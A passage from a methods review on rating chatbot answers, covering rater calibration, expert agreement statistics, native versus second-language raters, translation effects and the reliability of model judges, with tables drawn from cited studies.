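| Made raters defer to a mistaken colleague | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
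| Made raters remember the answers they discussed | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Removed raters or disputed answers | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Having an untrained group grade the same new answers would show whether those answers were just easier to grade. The team could also return disputed answers to the same raters a month later. A rater who gives the same grade for the same reason probably believes the grade is right, while one who changes it may have made a mistake the first time.

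*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) comes closest to this test. Seven psychology graduate students graded chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support on 20 features, such as whether a reply told the user what to do. After a workshop on their disagreements, they graded a different set of replies. The table gives the share of their grades that matched those of three clinical experts.

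| Reviewer | Before the workshop | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

With all seven reviewers included, the average rose from 73.6% to 77.4%, a gain of 3.8 points. The researchers then removed reviewer 7 and report an average gain of 4.6 points for the other six. The removal raised the panel's average to 78.8% without changing anyone's grading. Reviewer 6 was the weakest after the first round but went on to improve as much as anyone, so removing the weakest reviewer at that stage would have been premature.

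A gain of about four points is useful, especially since onboarding and workshops took only 15 hours, compared with 163 for the main grading. However, there was no untrained group, so the gain may reflect an easier second set. The experts who set the reference grades had also written the scheme, so the students may partly have learned to think like them. Whether a reply is too directive is a matter of judgment, so a similar experiment on incorrect content, using reference items with known errors, would better test whether training makes raters more accurate.

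In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators judged whether AI agents had followed company policy in 120 conversations with airline and retail customers, and agreed on 65.0% of them. They then held one meeting, planned in advance, and adopted a rule that an agent had complied if it corrected its mistake before the conversation ended. When they judged the same conversations again, agreement rose to 74.2% and AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306.

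Im attributes the low kappa to the large share of "yes" verdicts. The counts behind the coefficients also suggest that the new rule turned many conversations into easy passes without making the annotators better at finding the same violations. Disagreements fell from 42 to 31, but the number of conversations in which both annotators saw a violation fell from at least 30 to 13. After the meeting, one annotator still found 20 violations and the other 37.

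For incorrect content, calibration should get raters to judge by the evidence, and if they still disagree, that is usually a reason to check again. For unnecessary content, raters can learn the project's rule about repetition or asides, but comparing their scores with reference grades only shows whether they follow that rule, not whether every reader would want the same sentences cut.

### Why experts need calibration too

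Hiring experts does not guarantee agreement. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience assessed answers to 70 medication questions from hospital staff. Each question had one answer from physicians and one written by ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. The three raters' agreement on whether an answer contained false information had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486 (95% confidence interval 0.391 to 0.582).

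The least experienced doctor found false information in 32 of ChatGPT's answers. The other two found it in 23 and 39, so they must have disagreed about at least 16 answers. The doctors' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors, which a clearer instruction could have prevented. Training would do less to reduce differences in knowledge, because a short course can't teach a new doctor everything known by the specialist who flagged 39 answers, who had 23 years of experience.

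Alpha was much higher for the overall quality of information, at 0.789, but the sample made agreement easier. The doctors mostly gave the physicians' answers a 4 or 5 and ChatGPT's a 3 or lower, and they could almost always tell which was which. Agreeing on this obvious difference raises alpha, so the high value doesn't show that the doctors would agree on which of two chatbot answers was better.

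Agreement was even lower among the five rheumatologists in a study by Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*. Without any training in the scales, they graded answers from three chatbots and Google Search to 80 patient questions. The intraclass correlation was 0.109 for a single rater (0.091 to 0.129) and 0.379 for the average of all five. If $r$ is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of $k$ raters is

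$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.109$, a project would need about 33 rheumatologists to reach 0.8.

The doctors' published correlation covers empathy and comprehensibility as well as correctness, so it doesn't show that they disagreed widely about medical facts. Average grades for correctness were between 1.23 and 1.98, where 1 is excellent and 5 inadequate. Because the answers differed so little, even small disagreements would lower the correlation. Still, the doctors' expertise did not produce consistent grades. Patients, who graded somewhat different qualities, had single-rater correlations of 0.068 to 0.204.

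In another part of the study, two raters judged whether medical guidelines addressed each patient question, using 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for explicitly. Their weighted kappa was 0.867. This result suggests trying a narrower question with defined levels before hiring 28 more rheumatologists. It doesn't prove that better definitions would have helped the rheumatologists in the study, because the two raters' task was different and probably easier.

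### How little a small pilot proves

Experts who do calibrate often test their agreement on very few items. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared machines with human interpreters working from English into Chinese. Two raters with more than 15 years of experience independently graded five human interpretations and achieved impressive intraclass correlations:

| | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
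|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning | 0.970 | 0.741 to 0.997 |
| Quality of the Chinese | 0.926 | 0.270 to 0.992 |

Ding acknowledges that the data on the quality of the Chinese fit anything from poor to nearly perfect agreement. The raters scored everything else by consensus, so the main study could not narrow these intervals. The pilot also contained no machine output. Ding found that machines tended to distort meaning, whereas people tended to leave things out, and two raters who agree about omissions could still differ about distortions.

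Percent agreement has the same problem. If two raters agree on 80% of a random sample, the approximate 95% interval for their true agreement depends heavily on the size of the sample:

| Answers in the pilot | Answers with the same grade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Five or ten answers can improve a guide. If one rater counts omissions as errors and another doesn't, a single answer may reveal the difference. But if only one answer in 20 contains a serious error, a random pilot of ten has a 60% chance of containing none, and the raters won't discuss how to grade one. It is better to choose the first pilot by hand so that it includes every kind of fault, revise the guide, and then measure agreement on at least 100 new answers drawn at random.

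## Native speakers, second-language readers or model judges

Choosing raters for English is mostly a matter of money. For Assamese or Yoruba, the candidates might be a native speaker with no medical training, a doctor who learned the language as an adult, and a language model that will grade any text in seconds. Some researchers would accept only the native speaker. Others would accept the doctor after a language test, or let the model grade while people check a sample.

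### What native speakers can catch

An error can depend on a single letter. In Finnish, "Ruotsi voitti Suomen" means that Sweden beat Finland, and "Ruotsin voitti Suomi" means that Finland beat Sweden. The countries come in the same order, and only the *-n* marks the loser. A learner who relies on word order will misread the second sentence, and won't check a dictionary because every word looks familiar.

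Native speakers also tend to know local facts and customs. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked Claude in six languages how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers never mentioned Orthodox customs such as the *parastas*, a memorial service, or *coliva*, a wheat dish that mourners share. The advice they gave was sound, so a rater checking each claim would have found nothing wrong. Baluta, whose Romanian is near-native, argues that only an insider can notice this kind of omission.

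But native speakers don't always have local knowledge. A native English speaker from America is probably no more likely than a Finn to know that a rule applies in England but not in Scotland. A project that needs local knowledge should therefore also recruit by location. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia describes wars, accepted only residents of Japan for Japanese and residents of China for Chinese. The contractor for *MENLO*, whenever possible, recruited in places where people commonly use the language. It also checked where applicants lived and required everyone to pass a fluency certification.

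The main problem with requiring native speakers is finding enough of them. MEMERAG used only native speakers, but its five languages are among the most widely spoken in the world. CaLMQA, which included Fijian and Kirundi, had just one rater per language.

### What language learners can do

The most direct evidence on second-language raters predates today's chatbots. Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, recruited 36 people who were learning English, Korean or Indonesian, at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. The tasks were to:

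- decide whether a text was positive or negative
- mark the names of people, places and other entities
- decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither
- find the answer to a question in a paragraph.

One group of learners could use dictionaries, while the other saw a Google translation next to each text. Native speakers did the same tasks without help. The table gives averages across the languages and tasks. Agreement is the average overlap between two raters' labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

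| | Correct out of 10 | Agreement | Minutes per 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 8.53 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Learners with a dictionary | 7.72 | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| Learners with a translation | 7.31 | 0.67 | 6.5 |

The learners averaged 7.48 overall, or 7.66 without those at the basic level. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, so Yoo and colleagues conclude that an intermediate level is enough for texts like these. But even without the basic-level learners, the group got about nine more labels in every hundred wrong than the native speakers did.

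Voting helped the learners but not the native speakers. Individual learners were wrong about 25% of the time, but when three learners of different levels voted on each item, the error rate fell to 18% (an average of 21.5 items out of 120). Native speakers had an error rate of about 15% individually and 16% by vote (19 items). The comparison is rough because the individual scores gave partial credit on some tasks. Voting likely helped only the learners because they made different mistakes from one another, which voting can remove, while the native speakers tended to go wrong on the same items. Some of those items had unreliable official labels, so the native speakers may not have been wrong about them.

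However, three learners needed about 20 minutes in total for ten items, while one native speaker needed four minutes and was slightly more accurate. Native speakers are therefore the better choice when they are available. Yoo and colleagues recommend learners for languages in which native speakers are hard to find. Irish, for example, has about 73,000 people who use it daily as a first language and more than a million learners.

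None of the learners had to judge whether a statement was true. The two tasks closest to checking a chatbot's answer, comparing sentences and searching a paragraph, were also harder for them than the other two. But someone who checks facts can use sources in any language and may already know the subject. As an invented example, suppose a native speaker understands 99% of the false statements in a set of medical answers but recognizes only 60% of those as false, and so catches about 59% of the errors. A doctor reading in a second language who understands 90% of the statements and recognizes 90% of those as false catches 81%. A project might therefore prefer the doctor for questions about drugs. For questions about train times, which anyone can look up, the native speaker would probably do better.

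There seems to be no later experiment that compares learners with native speakers as raters of chatbot answers. A study of speech recognition gives weak evidence that including learners may lower agreement between raters. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024), 20 people per language scored automatic transcripts. The English and Malayalam raters were all native speakers, but the Arabic raters included advanced learners because the researchers could not find native speakers locally. Agreement on how to rank the transcripts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for English, 0.56 for Malayalam and 0.34 for Arabic. The learners may have caused the lower agreement in Arabic, but the Arabic transcripts were different texts with different errors, and native speakers might also have disagreed about them.

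### Testing whether a rater can read

The easiest way to check raters' language skills is to ask them how well they read and write. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which examines why people disagree about whether a statement follows from a text or an image, used 21 raters who worked in English. Most were not native speakers, and they rated their own reading and writing on a six-point scale. Thennal D K and colleagues also relied on self-ratings. These ratings can miss comprehension errors because people who misread a sentence usually don't know it.

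Certificates are more objective. Many follow the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native users. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) accepted native speakers and people at C2. Yoo and colleagues accepted much lower proficiency because they wanted to compare levels, and they used exam scores for everyone above the basic level. But a certificate may test the wrong skill. Some of their Indonesian learners could qualify through an oral interview, although every task required reading. *MENLO*'s expert raters also had a 30-minute language interview, which may be a poor measure of how closely someone reads.

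A reading test is closer to what raters do, if it is hard enough. In *AGREE*, Chan, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 20 reading questions from TOEFL Junior, an English exam for students aged 11 and over, before they could rate grammar exercises. The 79 workers averaged 96%. Such a test can exclude people who can't read English, but it can't separate careful readers from adequate ones when nearly everyone gets at least 18 questions right.

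A reading test for raters is better if it uses the material they will see. Before each session, Yoo and colleagues asked learners about the meaning of ten words from that session's texts. Basic learners got an average of 7.3 right, intermediate learners 8.9 and advanced learners 9.3. A project that grades chatbots could also plant errors that depend on a single word or ending, some in the target language and some in the rater's native language. A rater who catches eight out of ten errors in the native language but only three out of ten in the target language has trouble reading the target language. If the rater catches only three out of ten in both, the trouble is with checking, which a language certificate would not have revealed.

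For *ExCAM*, a tool for finding cultural errors in generated text, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) had four people check 100 items. They could skip any item in a language they didn't speak, and one of them could skip up to 12. If they could read an item but didn't know the culture, they had to consult reliable sources online. Skipping is better than guessing, but it left only two raters for each German, Chinese or Japanese item. There were only six items each in Chinese and Japanese, so a single disagreement changes the agreement rate in either language by 17 percentage points.

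A team can also assign each language to one of its members. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), five authors rated answers in six languages, with one author covering two. Each language had 180 answers. Raters could mark an answer as unjudgeable, and did so in 37 of the 972 ratings that the team kept. With only one rater per language, though, a harsh rater can't be distinguished from a chatbot that makes more mistakes in that language.

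Baluta was the only reviewer for all six languages, so at least the same standards applied to each. Baluta's level in each language was 3+ or higher on a US government scale from 0 to 5, where 3 is enough for professional work. But no one else could check the judgments, and Baluta acknowledges that official assessments on this scale normally require two assessors.

### Rating a translation

A project can also translate the answers into a language that its experts read well. An Indian cardiologist could then grade answers written in Assamese, Hindi and Tamil without knowing all three languages. However, the grades may reflect the quality of the translation rather than that of the original answers.

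Translation can make a correct answer wrong. If a German answer says that a pharmacy closes "um halb acht", this means 7:30, but a translator might write "half eight", which means 8:30 in Britain. Translation can also hide errors. When the original is clumsy or ambiguous, a model translating it may choose the reading that makes sense and write a clear English sentence, so the rater never learns that the user had to guess.

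Translation can also change the force of a word. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) marked phrases in which chatbots contradicted or affirmed a user's false statement. For answers in German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, a lead annotator first labelled a machine translation into English, and two native speakers then corrected the labels against the original. In some cases the lead annotator had marked words such as "vivid" and "practical" as praise. Both German speakers rejected such labels for the original words, *bildhafte* and *praxisnah*. The translations were reasonable, but the English words sounded more flattering than the German ones.

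*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in India. The researchers tested translating users' questions into English before the system searched its medical documents. The average correctness score of its answers worsened slightly, from 1.60 to 1.65 on a scale where 1 is best and 3 is worst. The researchers explain this by saying that translation can distort how people describe their symptoms and how severe they are. A model graded these answers, and the test concerned searching rather than rating, but a human rater who sees only the translation would miss the same details.

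Professional translation doesn't remove the problem. The raters in the study by Yeom and colleagues also audited translated test questions. They found major defects in 38 of 144 items from a public set that professionals had translated, and in 23 of these the answer options no longer matched the originals. Some of the defects may have come from assembling the files rather than from the translation. Two other sets, which the researchers had translated with Claude and checked themselves, each had one major defect in 144 items.

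A popular way to check a translation is to translate it back into the original language and compare the result with the original text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses this method to compare models across 29 languages. It cites evidence that round-trip quality correlates with one-way translation quality, but also an old objection that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee a faithful intermediate translation. For example, if "half eight" (8:30) becomes "halb acht" (7:30) in German and then "half eight" again, the English matches the original even though the German is an hour early. The method is therefore better for comparing translation systems than for deciding whether to trust a particular sentence.

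Translation is safest for finding errors in dates, figures and names, which a rater can often compare with the original without understanding the rest. It is reasonably safe for judging whether a passage is irrelevant to the question, since that usually depends on the topic. It is riskier for judging repetition, because a translator may use one English word for two different words in the original. Raters should see the original beside the translation, and someone who reads the language should confirm each error the raters report. That person should also check some of the answers the raters passed for errors hidden by the translation.

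### How closely model judges match people

The case for model judges is that they read many languages, cost little and can grade every answer, so people need to check only a sample. Early results were mixed. In 2023 GPT-4 matched the majority of three human raters on 97% of grades in English but only 78% in Japanese, and it tended to score too high, according to Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*

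More recent models still show differences between languages. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the labels in *Pushback in a Haystack*.

| | Between two native speakers | Between native speakers and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Gemini came close to human agreement in English and was furthest from it in Yoruba. But outside English, both native speakers started from the same suggested labels, which probably raised their agreement. The English pair is a fairer benchmark, and Gemini's kappa in Yoruba falls short of it by about 0.15, rather than 0.22. The task was to find contradiction and affirmation, so the figures don't measure how well Gemini would recognize false statements.

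Yeom and colleagues used M-Prometheus-14B, a small open model that other researchers built for grading in many languages, to judge whether answers were correct. Overall, it agreed with the human raters on 80.3% of answers (kappa 0.60). On free-text questions about history, geography, society and celebrities, it marked the same share of answers correct as the human raters did in English and Korean, but its share was 11 percentage points lower than theirs in Chinese and 14 points lower in Hindi.

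With about 50 answers per language, a 14-point difference is only seven answers. Each language had only one human rater, so the difference in Hindi may come from a lenient rater rather than a harsh model. The model is also far less capable than the strongest ones, so the results are weak evidence of how those would judge.

On multiple-choice questions, the judge was too lenient. It marked 66% of answers correct, compared with 38% for the human raters, and accepted 55 answers in which the rater had found the chosen option wrong. Checking the chosen letters against the answer key showed that ten chatbots were 19.8 percentage points less accurate when the question was in Hindi than when it was in English. The judge's grades showed a gap of only 3.8 points. No single correction to the judge's scores would have fixed both errors, since it was too harsh on one kind of question and too lenient on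 another.

A judge's knowledge can also be too general. Jha and colleagues used Gemini Pro to grade answers to 781 real questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. An early version agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down guidance that was correct for India and scored fluent but unsupported claims above an honest "I don't know". The researchers improved the judge by giving it the passages the chatbot had retrieved and asking whether they supported the answer. This is a sensible remedy, but the grade now measures whether the passages support the answer, so the judge will pass an outdated answer that repeats an outdated passage.

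Three maternal-health experts then graded 59 answers. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa.

| | Between experts | Between the judge and the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Communication quality | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Localization | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The judge's correctness scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.29 points on the three-point scale, about as much as the experts differed from each other (0.27). This looks better than the kappa, but small differences are easy to achieve when most answers get good grades. Jha and colleagues also don't report agreement separately for each language, so the judge could match the experts well in English and poorly in Assamese.

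The judge also graded unnecessary content, called "spillage". Adding safety checks to the chatbot reduced the judge's spillage score from 1.18 to 1.03. But the experts didn't grade spillage separately. Their form included conciseness under communication quality, and the researchers compared the communication grade with the judge's scores for completeness and tone. The study therefore doesn't show whether the experts would have found the same material unnecessary. The experts also barely agreed with each other about communication quality.

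Fluency is a poor guide to whether a model can judge a language. Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Linguists had written the sentences and selected the ones that were hardest for models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. Models that translated competently often scored near chance, and they accepted ungrammatical sentences more often than they rejected grammatical ones. Models would probably do better on ordinary text, since these sentences were chosen for difficulty, and the test covered grammar rather than facts. But word endings in a language like Finnish can show who beat whom, so a judge that overlooks them could also get facts wrong.

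### When model judges agree with each other

Several model judges can agree more closely than several people do, but agreement alone doesn't show that their scores are good, because models trained on much the same text may share the same gaps. For example, a second model might also have marked down the Indian medical guidance, and the two would then have agreed perfectly.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error. Three model judges all miss the same 12 errors, while three people each miss four errors that the other two find. None of the six marks a correct answer as wrong.

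| | Three model judges | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two | 100% | 92% |
| Accuracy of each | 88% | 96% |
| Errors found by majority vote | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The human raters disagree more because their mistakes are independent, which is also why they find every error when they vote. Adding more judges who miss the same errors would not find any of the missing 12.

Burkert and colleagues sensibly drew their panel of judges from three companies, measured whether the judges favoured their own companies' models, and compared the judges' scores with those of professional annotators. The judges' task was also easier because they compared two English texts and didn't need to read the other language.

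A project can estimate how many errors a model judge misses by having people read a random sample of the answers it passed in each language. If the judge passes 900 Hindi answers and people find errors in five of the 100 they reread, about 45 of the 900 probably contain errors. The 95% interval runs from roughly 20 to 100, so a project that wants a precise figure needs a larger sample. It also needs people who read Hindi well enough to notice what the judge missed. A model judge reduces the number of human ratings a project needs, but the project still has to choose between native speakers and second-language readers to provide them.

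## What imperfect reading does to scores and to agreement

A rater who reads a language imperfectly may overlook a false statement, which makes the measured amount of incorrect content too low, or misread a true statement as false, which makes it too high. No study seems to have measured either effect directly on chatbot answers, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging news or search results in a second language.

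### How weak readers go wrong

A rater who overlooks one small word can take a sentence to mean its opposite. "Die EU nahm Zypern 2004 nicht auf" is German for "The EU did not admit Cyprus in 2004", which is false. A rater who skips *nicht* ("not") will think the sentence is true and pass it. If the sentence were about Turkey, it would be true, and the same mistake would make the rater flag it as false.

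Words such as "may" and "probably" are also easy to misjudge. In *Learners’ Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse*, Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović (2026) showed 15 English sentences to 91 agriculture students in Belgrade, most with elementary or intermediate English, and asked how certain each sentence's author was. The students were right 73% of the time when the author was certain, 53% when the author thought something probable, and 31% when the author thought it merely possible. One sentence used "potential" to mark a possibility, and 49 of the 91 students thought its author was completely certain.

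A rater who makes this mistake could mark a careful answer as false because they think it claims more than the evidence supports. They could also pass an answer that says "reduces pain" where the source says "may reduce pain".

Students with better English did better, though the correlation was modest (0.30). The study didn't include native speakers, who might have struggled too. Đorđević and colleagues cite a small 1996 study in which native English speakers were largely unaware of such qualifiers.

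Readers can also notice a qualifier and dislike it. In *Los matizadores*, 30 Spanish researchers read English academic texts and often failed to identify the qualifiers or considered them evasive. A rater who finds qualifiers evasive might mark a justified "probably" as unnecessary.

A weak reader may also mistake fluent text for true text, perhaps because working out what a sentence means leaves less attention for judging whether it is right. The evidence is mixed. In *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language*, Muda, Pennycook and colleagues (2023) tested 570 proficient bilinguals and found that they were less accurate at telling true news from false in their foreign language. But in the two experiments of *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does*, university students found fake news about equally credible in either language. Both studies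 varied the language but not how smoothly the text read, so neither isolates the effect of fluency. Raters can also avoid this mistake by looking claims up, provided they have understood them.

The opposite mistake is to report awkward language as a factual error. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that people marking errors in translations occasionally blamed the translation for bad writing that was already in the original. A rater who can't make sense of a clumsy sentence might similarly notice a real fault but wrongly call the sentence false.

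TIRF's bibliography *Raters and Rating Scales* (2025) lists work from 1996 onwards on whether native and non-native examiners grade language tests differently. The results may not apply to raters of incorrect content, because examiners are supposed to grade the language and these raters have to ignore it.

A rater may cross out a passage as unnecessary because it was hard to follow. In *Effects of foreign language and task scenario on relevance assessment*, Hansen and Karlgren (2005) asked 28 Swedish speakers who were fluent in English to judge how relevant documents were to a search. The participants took longer over English documents than Swedish ones and matched the reference judgments less well, especially for the hardest searches. *Continued Experiments on Cross-Language Relevance Assessment* (Karlgren and Hansen, 2004) reports the same pattern for readers with near-native English, so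 even very good second-language readers may judge relevance less well than they would in their first language.

Readers who made worse judgments may have dismissed documents they found difficult, or they may have kept documents because they weren't sure. Under the illustrative four-level scale for unnecessary content, raters are supposed to keep material when in doubt, so a weak reader who followed it would probably mark too little content as unnecessary.

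Raters who know they are unsure may choose a safe grade, such as the middle one or "no issues". The closest evidence is very thin. In *iCLEF 2001 at Maryland*, Wang and Oard had four people judge French documents from English translations, some produced by a full translation system and some made word by word with a bilingual list. The four used the grade "somewhat relevant" differently for the two kinds of translation, so use of the middle grade may depend partly on how well people can follow what they read.

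The official scoring in that experiment then counted "somewhat relevant", "unsure" and "not judged" as "not relevant". A project that counted every "don't know" as "no issues" would make the same mistake, but it would raise the chatbot's score.

### Two raters who miss half the errors

Suppose two raters check 100 answers, 30 of which contain an error, and each wrongly flags 5% of the 70 sound answers. If they are good readers, each catches 90% of the errors. If they are poor readers, each catches 50%, and their mistakes may be independent or they may both miss the same half.

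| | Both catch 90% | Both catch 50%, independently | Both catch the same 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by each rater | 30.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Errors that both miss | 0.3 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Percent agreement | 88% | 78% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| AC1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Some of the figures are fractions because they are averages. The good readers both flag 24.3 of the answers with errors (30 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.175 of the sound ones (70 × 0.05 × 0.05). They both pass 63.475 answers, so they agree on 87.95%. Each flags 30.5% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.305² + 0.695², or 0.576. Kappa is therefore (0.8795 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576), or 0.72.

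When the poor readers make independent mistakes, kappa falls to 0.28, which gives a coordinator good reason to investigate. When they miss the same errors, kappa is 0.78, higher than for the good readers, even though half the errors go unseen. High agreement therefore can't rule out poor reading. In both cases, the chatbot appears to have errors in 18.5% of its answers instead of 30%.

AC1 shows the problem less clearly than kappa does here. It falls only from 0.79 to 0.69 when independent poor readers replace the good ones, so a project that reported only AC1 could easily miss the problem.

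Raters are especially likely to share mistakes if they have the same native language. For example, the English word "eventually" looks like the German *eventuell*, which means "possibly". Two German speakers could both read "the drug will eventually damage the liver" as "the drug may damage the liver" and agree that it is correct. Raters can also share mistakes because they start from the same material, such as the suggested labels in *Pushback in a Haystack*, which came from machine translations.

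If a good reader and a poor one rate answers independently, kappa is 0.43, and the good reader flags 12 more answers per hundred. A coordinator could mistake this gap for a difference in severity and adjust the poor reader's scores upwards. The average might then be right, but the coordinator still wouldn't know which of the passed answers were wrong.

False alarms can make missed errors even harder to detect. Suppose both raters catch the same 15 errors and also flag the same 14 error-free answers because the writing is poor. Each rater reports 29 faulty answers, which is almost the true number, and their kappa is 1. Yet they have missed half the errors, and nearly half their flags are wrong.

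### Why agreement differs between languages

The language with the lowest agreement does not necessarily have the worst raters, because agreement also depends on how many errors there are and how obvious they are. If only 3 of the 100 answers contained an error, instead of 30, the two good readers' kappa would fall from 0.72 to 0.30, about the same as for the independent poor readers.

A study of dictionary examples shows how misleading the comparison can be. In *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants*, Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan (2024) had language models write sentences in French, Indonesian and Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, along with English translations. Two native speakers per language rated 100 sentence pairs. The table gives their average overall rating and Krippendorff's alpha for four separate qualities.

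| | French | Indonesian | Tetun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overall rating (1 to 5) | 4.68 | 4.41 | 3.74 |
| Alpha: shows typical use | 0.378 | 0.517 | 0.548 |
| Alpha: informative | −0.047 | −0.269 | 0.449 |
| Alpha: easy to understand | 0.264 | −0.036 | 0.519 |
| Alpha: correct translation | 0.136 | −0.093 | 0.529 |

The raters agreed most about Tetun, the language in which the models did worst. Merx and colleagues suggest that the mistakes in Tetun were more pronounced and so took less subtle judgment to recognize. In French, the raters had little to disagree about, because more than 95% of the examples got a "yes" for each quality. In Indonesian, the raters disagreed partly because one was stricter, giving an average of 4.09 while the other gave 4.73.

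The published alphas for the overall rating are identical to those for correct translation in all three languages. This looks like a copying error, so the last row may be unreliable, but the other rows still support the explanation. All six raters were native speakers of the language they rated, so poor reading of French or Indonesian is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

Agreement between native speakers also varied widely in *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models solve riddles about local culture. Native speakers graded the models' answers, and in 19 communities a second native speaker independently graded a sample, about 4,000 answers in all. Kappa for their judgments of correctness was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. The range excludes two communities where the models gave too few correct answers.

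Luganda was among the eight communities where the models did worst, so many of the answers may have been plainly wrong, as in Tetun. The riddles usually had answers of one to four words, and raters could see the reference answer, so agreement on whole paragraphs would probably be lower. A project that found a similar range among second-language raters would need further evidence to attribute that range to their reading.

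The study's two model judges agreed closely on which answers were correct, but about two thirds of their errors were the same. Both accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected.

Disagreement between the judges was a useful sign that an answer was hard to grade. The two native speakers disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers where the judges disagreed, compared with about 3% of those where the judges agreed. A project could use disagreement between judges to choose answers for closer human checking, as long as it also checks some where the judges agree.

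### Students reading English as a second language

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied raters who were all non-native readers of English. Twenty-four linguistics students, 15 of them native German speakers, read transcripts of TED talks. They decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation, and if so, whether it was a feeling, a judgment of someone's behaviour or an assessment of a thing. Two students labelled each talk. A senior researcher with near-native English labelled 40 sentences from each of 11 subject areas as a reference.

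The students' agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative varied by topic. Kappa was at least 0.51 for entertainment, politics, education and technology, but much lower for history and psychology. Imamovic and colleagues partly blame the students' English, along with tiredness, lack of interest and unfamiliar topics.

The study can't separate these causes, because it had no native speakers for comparison and different students worked on different subjects. Students with excellent English disagreed too. One, like the senior researcher, labelled "We have knowledge" as a positive assessment, while another took it as a statement of fact. Native speakers might well have disagreed in the same way.

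Some disagreements do look like the result of incomplete reading. In one long sentence, a speaker says that biologists get "furious" about a remark and then that there is "absolutely" no evidence yet for life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the first part and the other only the second. Each had missed something the other found, like the independent poor readers in the model, and their disagreement revealed both omissions. Splitting the sentence into two clauses before labelling would have made either part harder to overlook.

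The entertainment talks are more worrying. The students agreed with each other more on these than on any other subject, but when the senior researcher's labels were included, agreement was among the lowest. It seems the students often made the same decision and the researcher thought it was wrong, as with the poor readers who miss the same errors.

The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers measured agreement between the students with kappa, but agreement among all three people with alpha and on only a sample of the sentences. The reference was also one person's view of a subjective question.

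### Planted errors and other checks

The most direct way to find out what raters miss is to give them answers with planted errors. *HalluVerse25* (2025) describes sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish with made-up content added. After 45 minutes of training, two native speakers per language checked whether each edit had worked and what kind of error it had introduced. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.748 for English, 0.719 for Arabic and 0.805 for Turkish. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) used a similar procedure and reached an average of 0.83.

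These projects used raters to check the errors, not to test the raters themselves, so the procedure needs two changes to serve as a reading test. First, raters should see only the edited answer. In these projects they also saw the original text and could simply look for what had changed. Second, the raters gave the same label to ungrammatical edits and to edits that added nothing false. A reading test should have separate labels for these, to show whether a rater confuses clumsy language with false statements.

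Each item in the test can target a particular mistake:

| Planted item | What a wrong grade suggests |
|---|---|
| An answer in which someone has removed "not" or changed "may" to "will" | The rater misses small words |
| A smooth, confident paragraph with a wrong date | The rater trusts fluent text or doesn't check facts |
| A true answer in clumsy language | The rater treats bad style as an error |
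| A difficult passage that the user needs | The rater crosses out what is hard to read |
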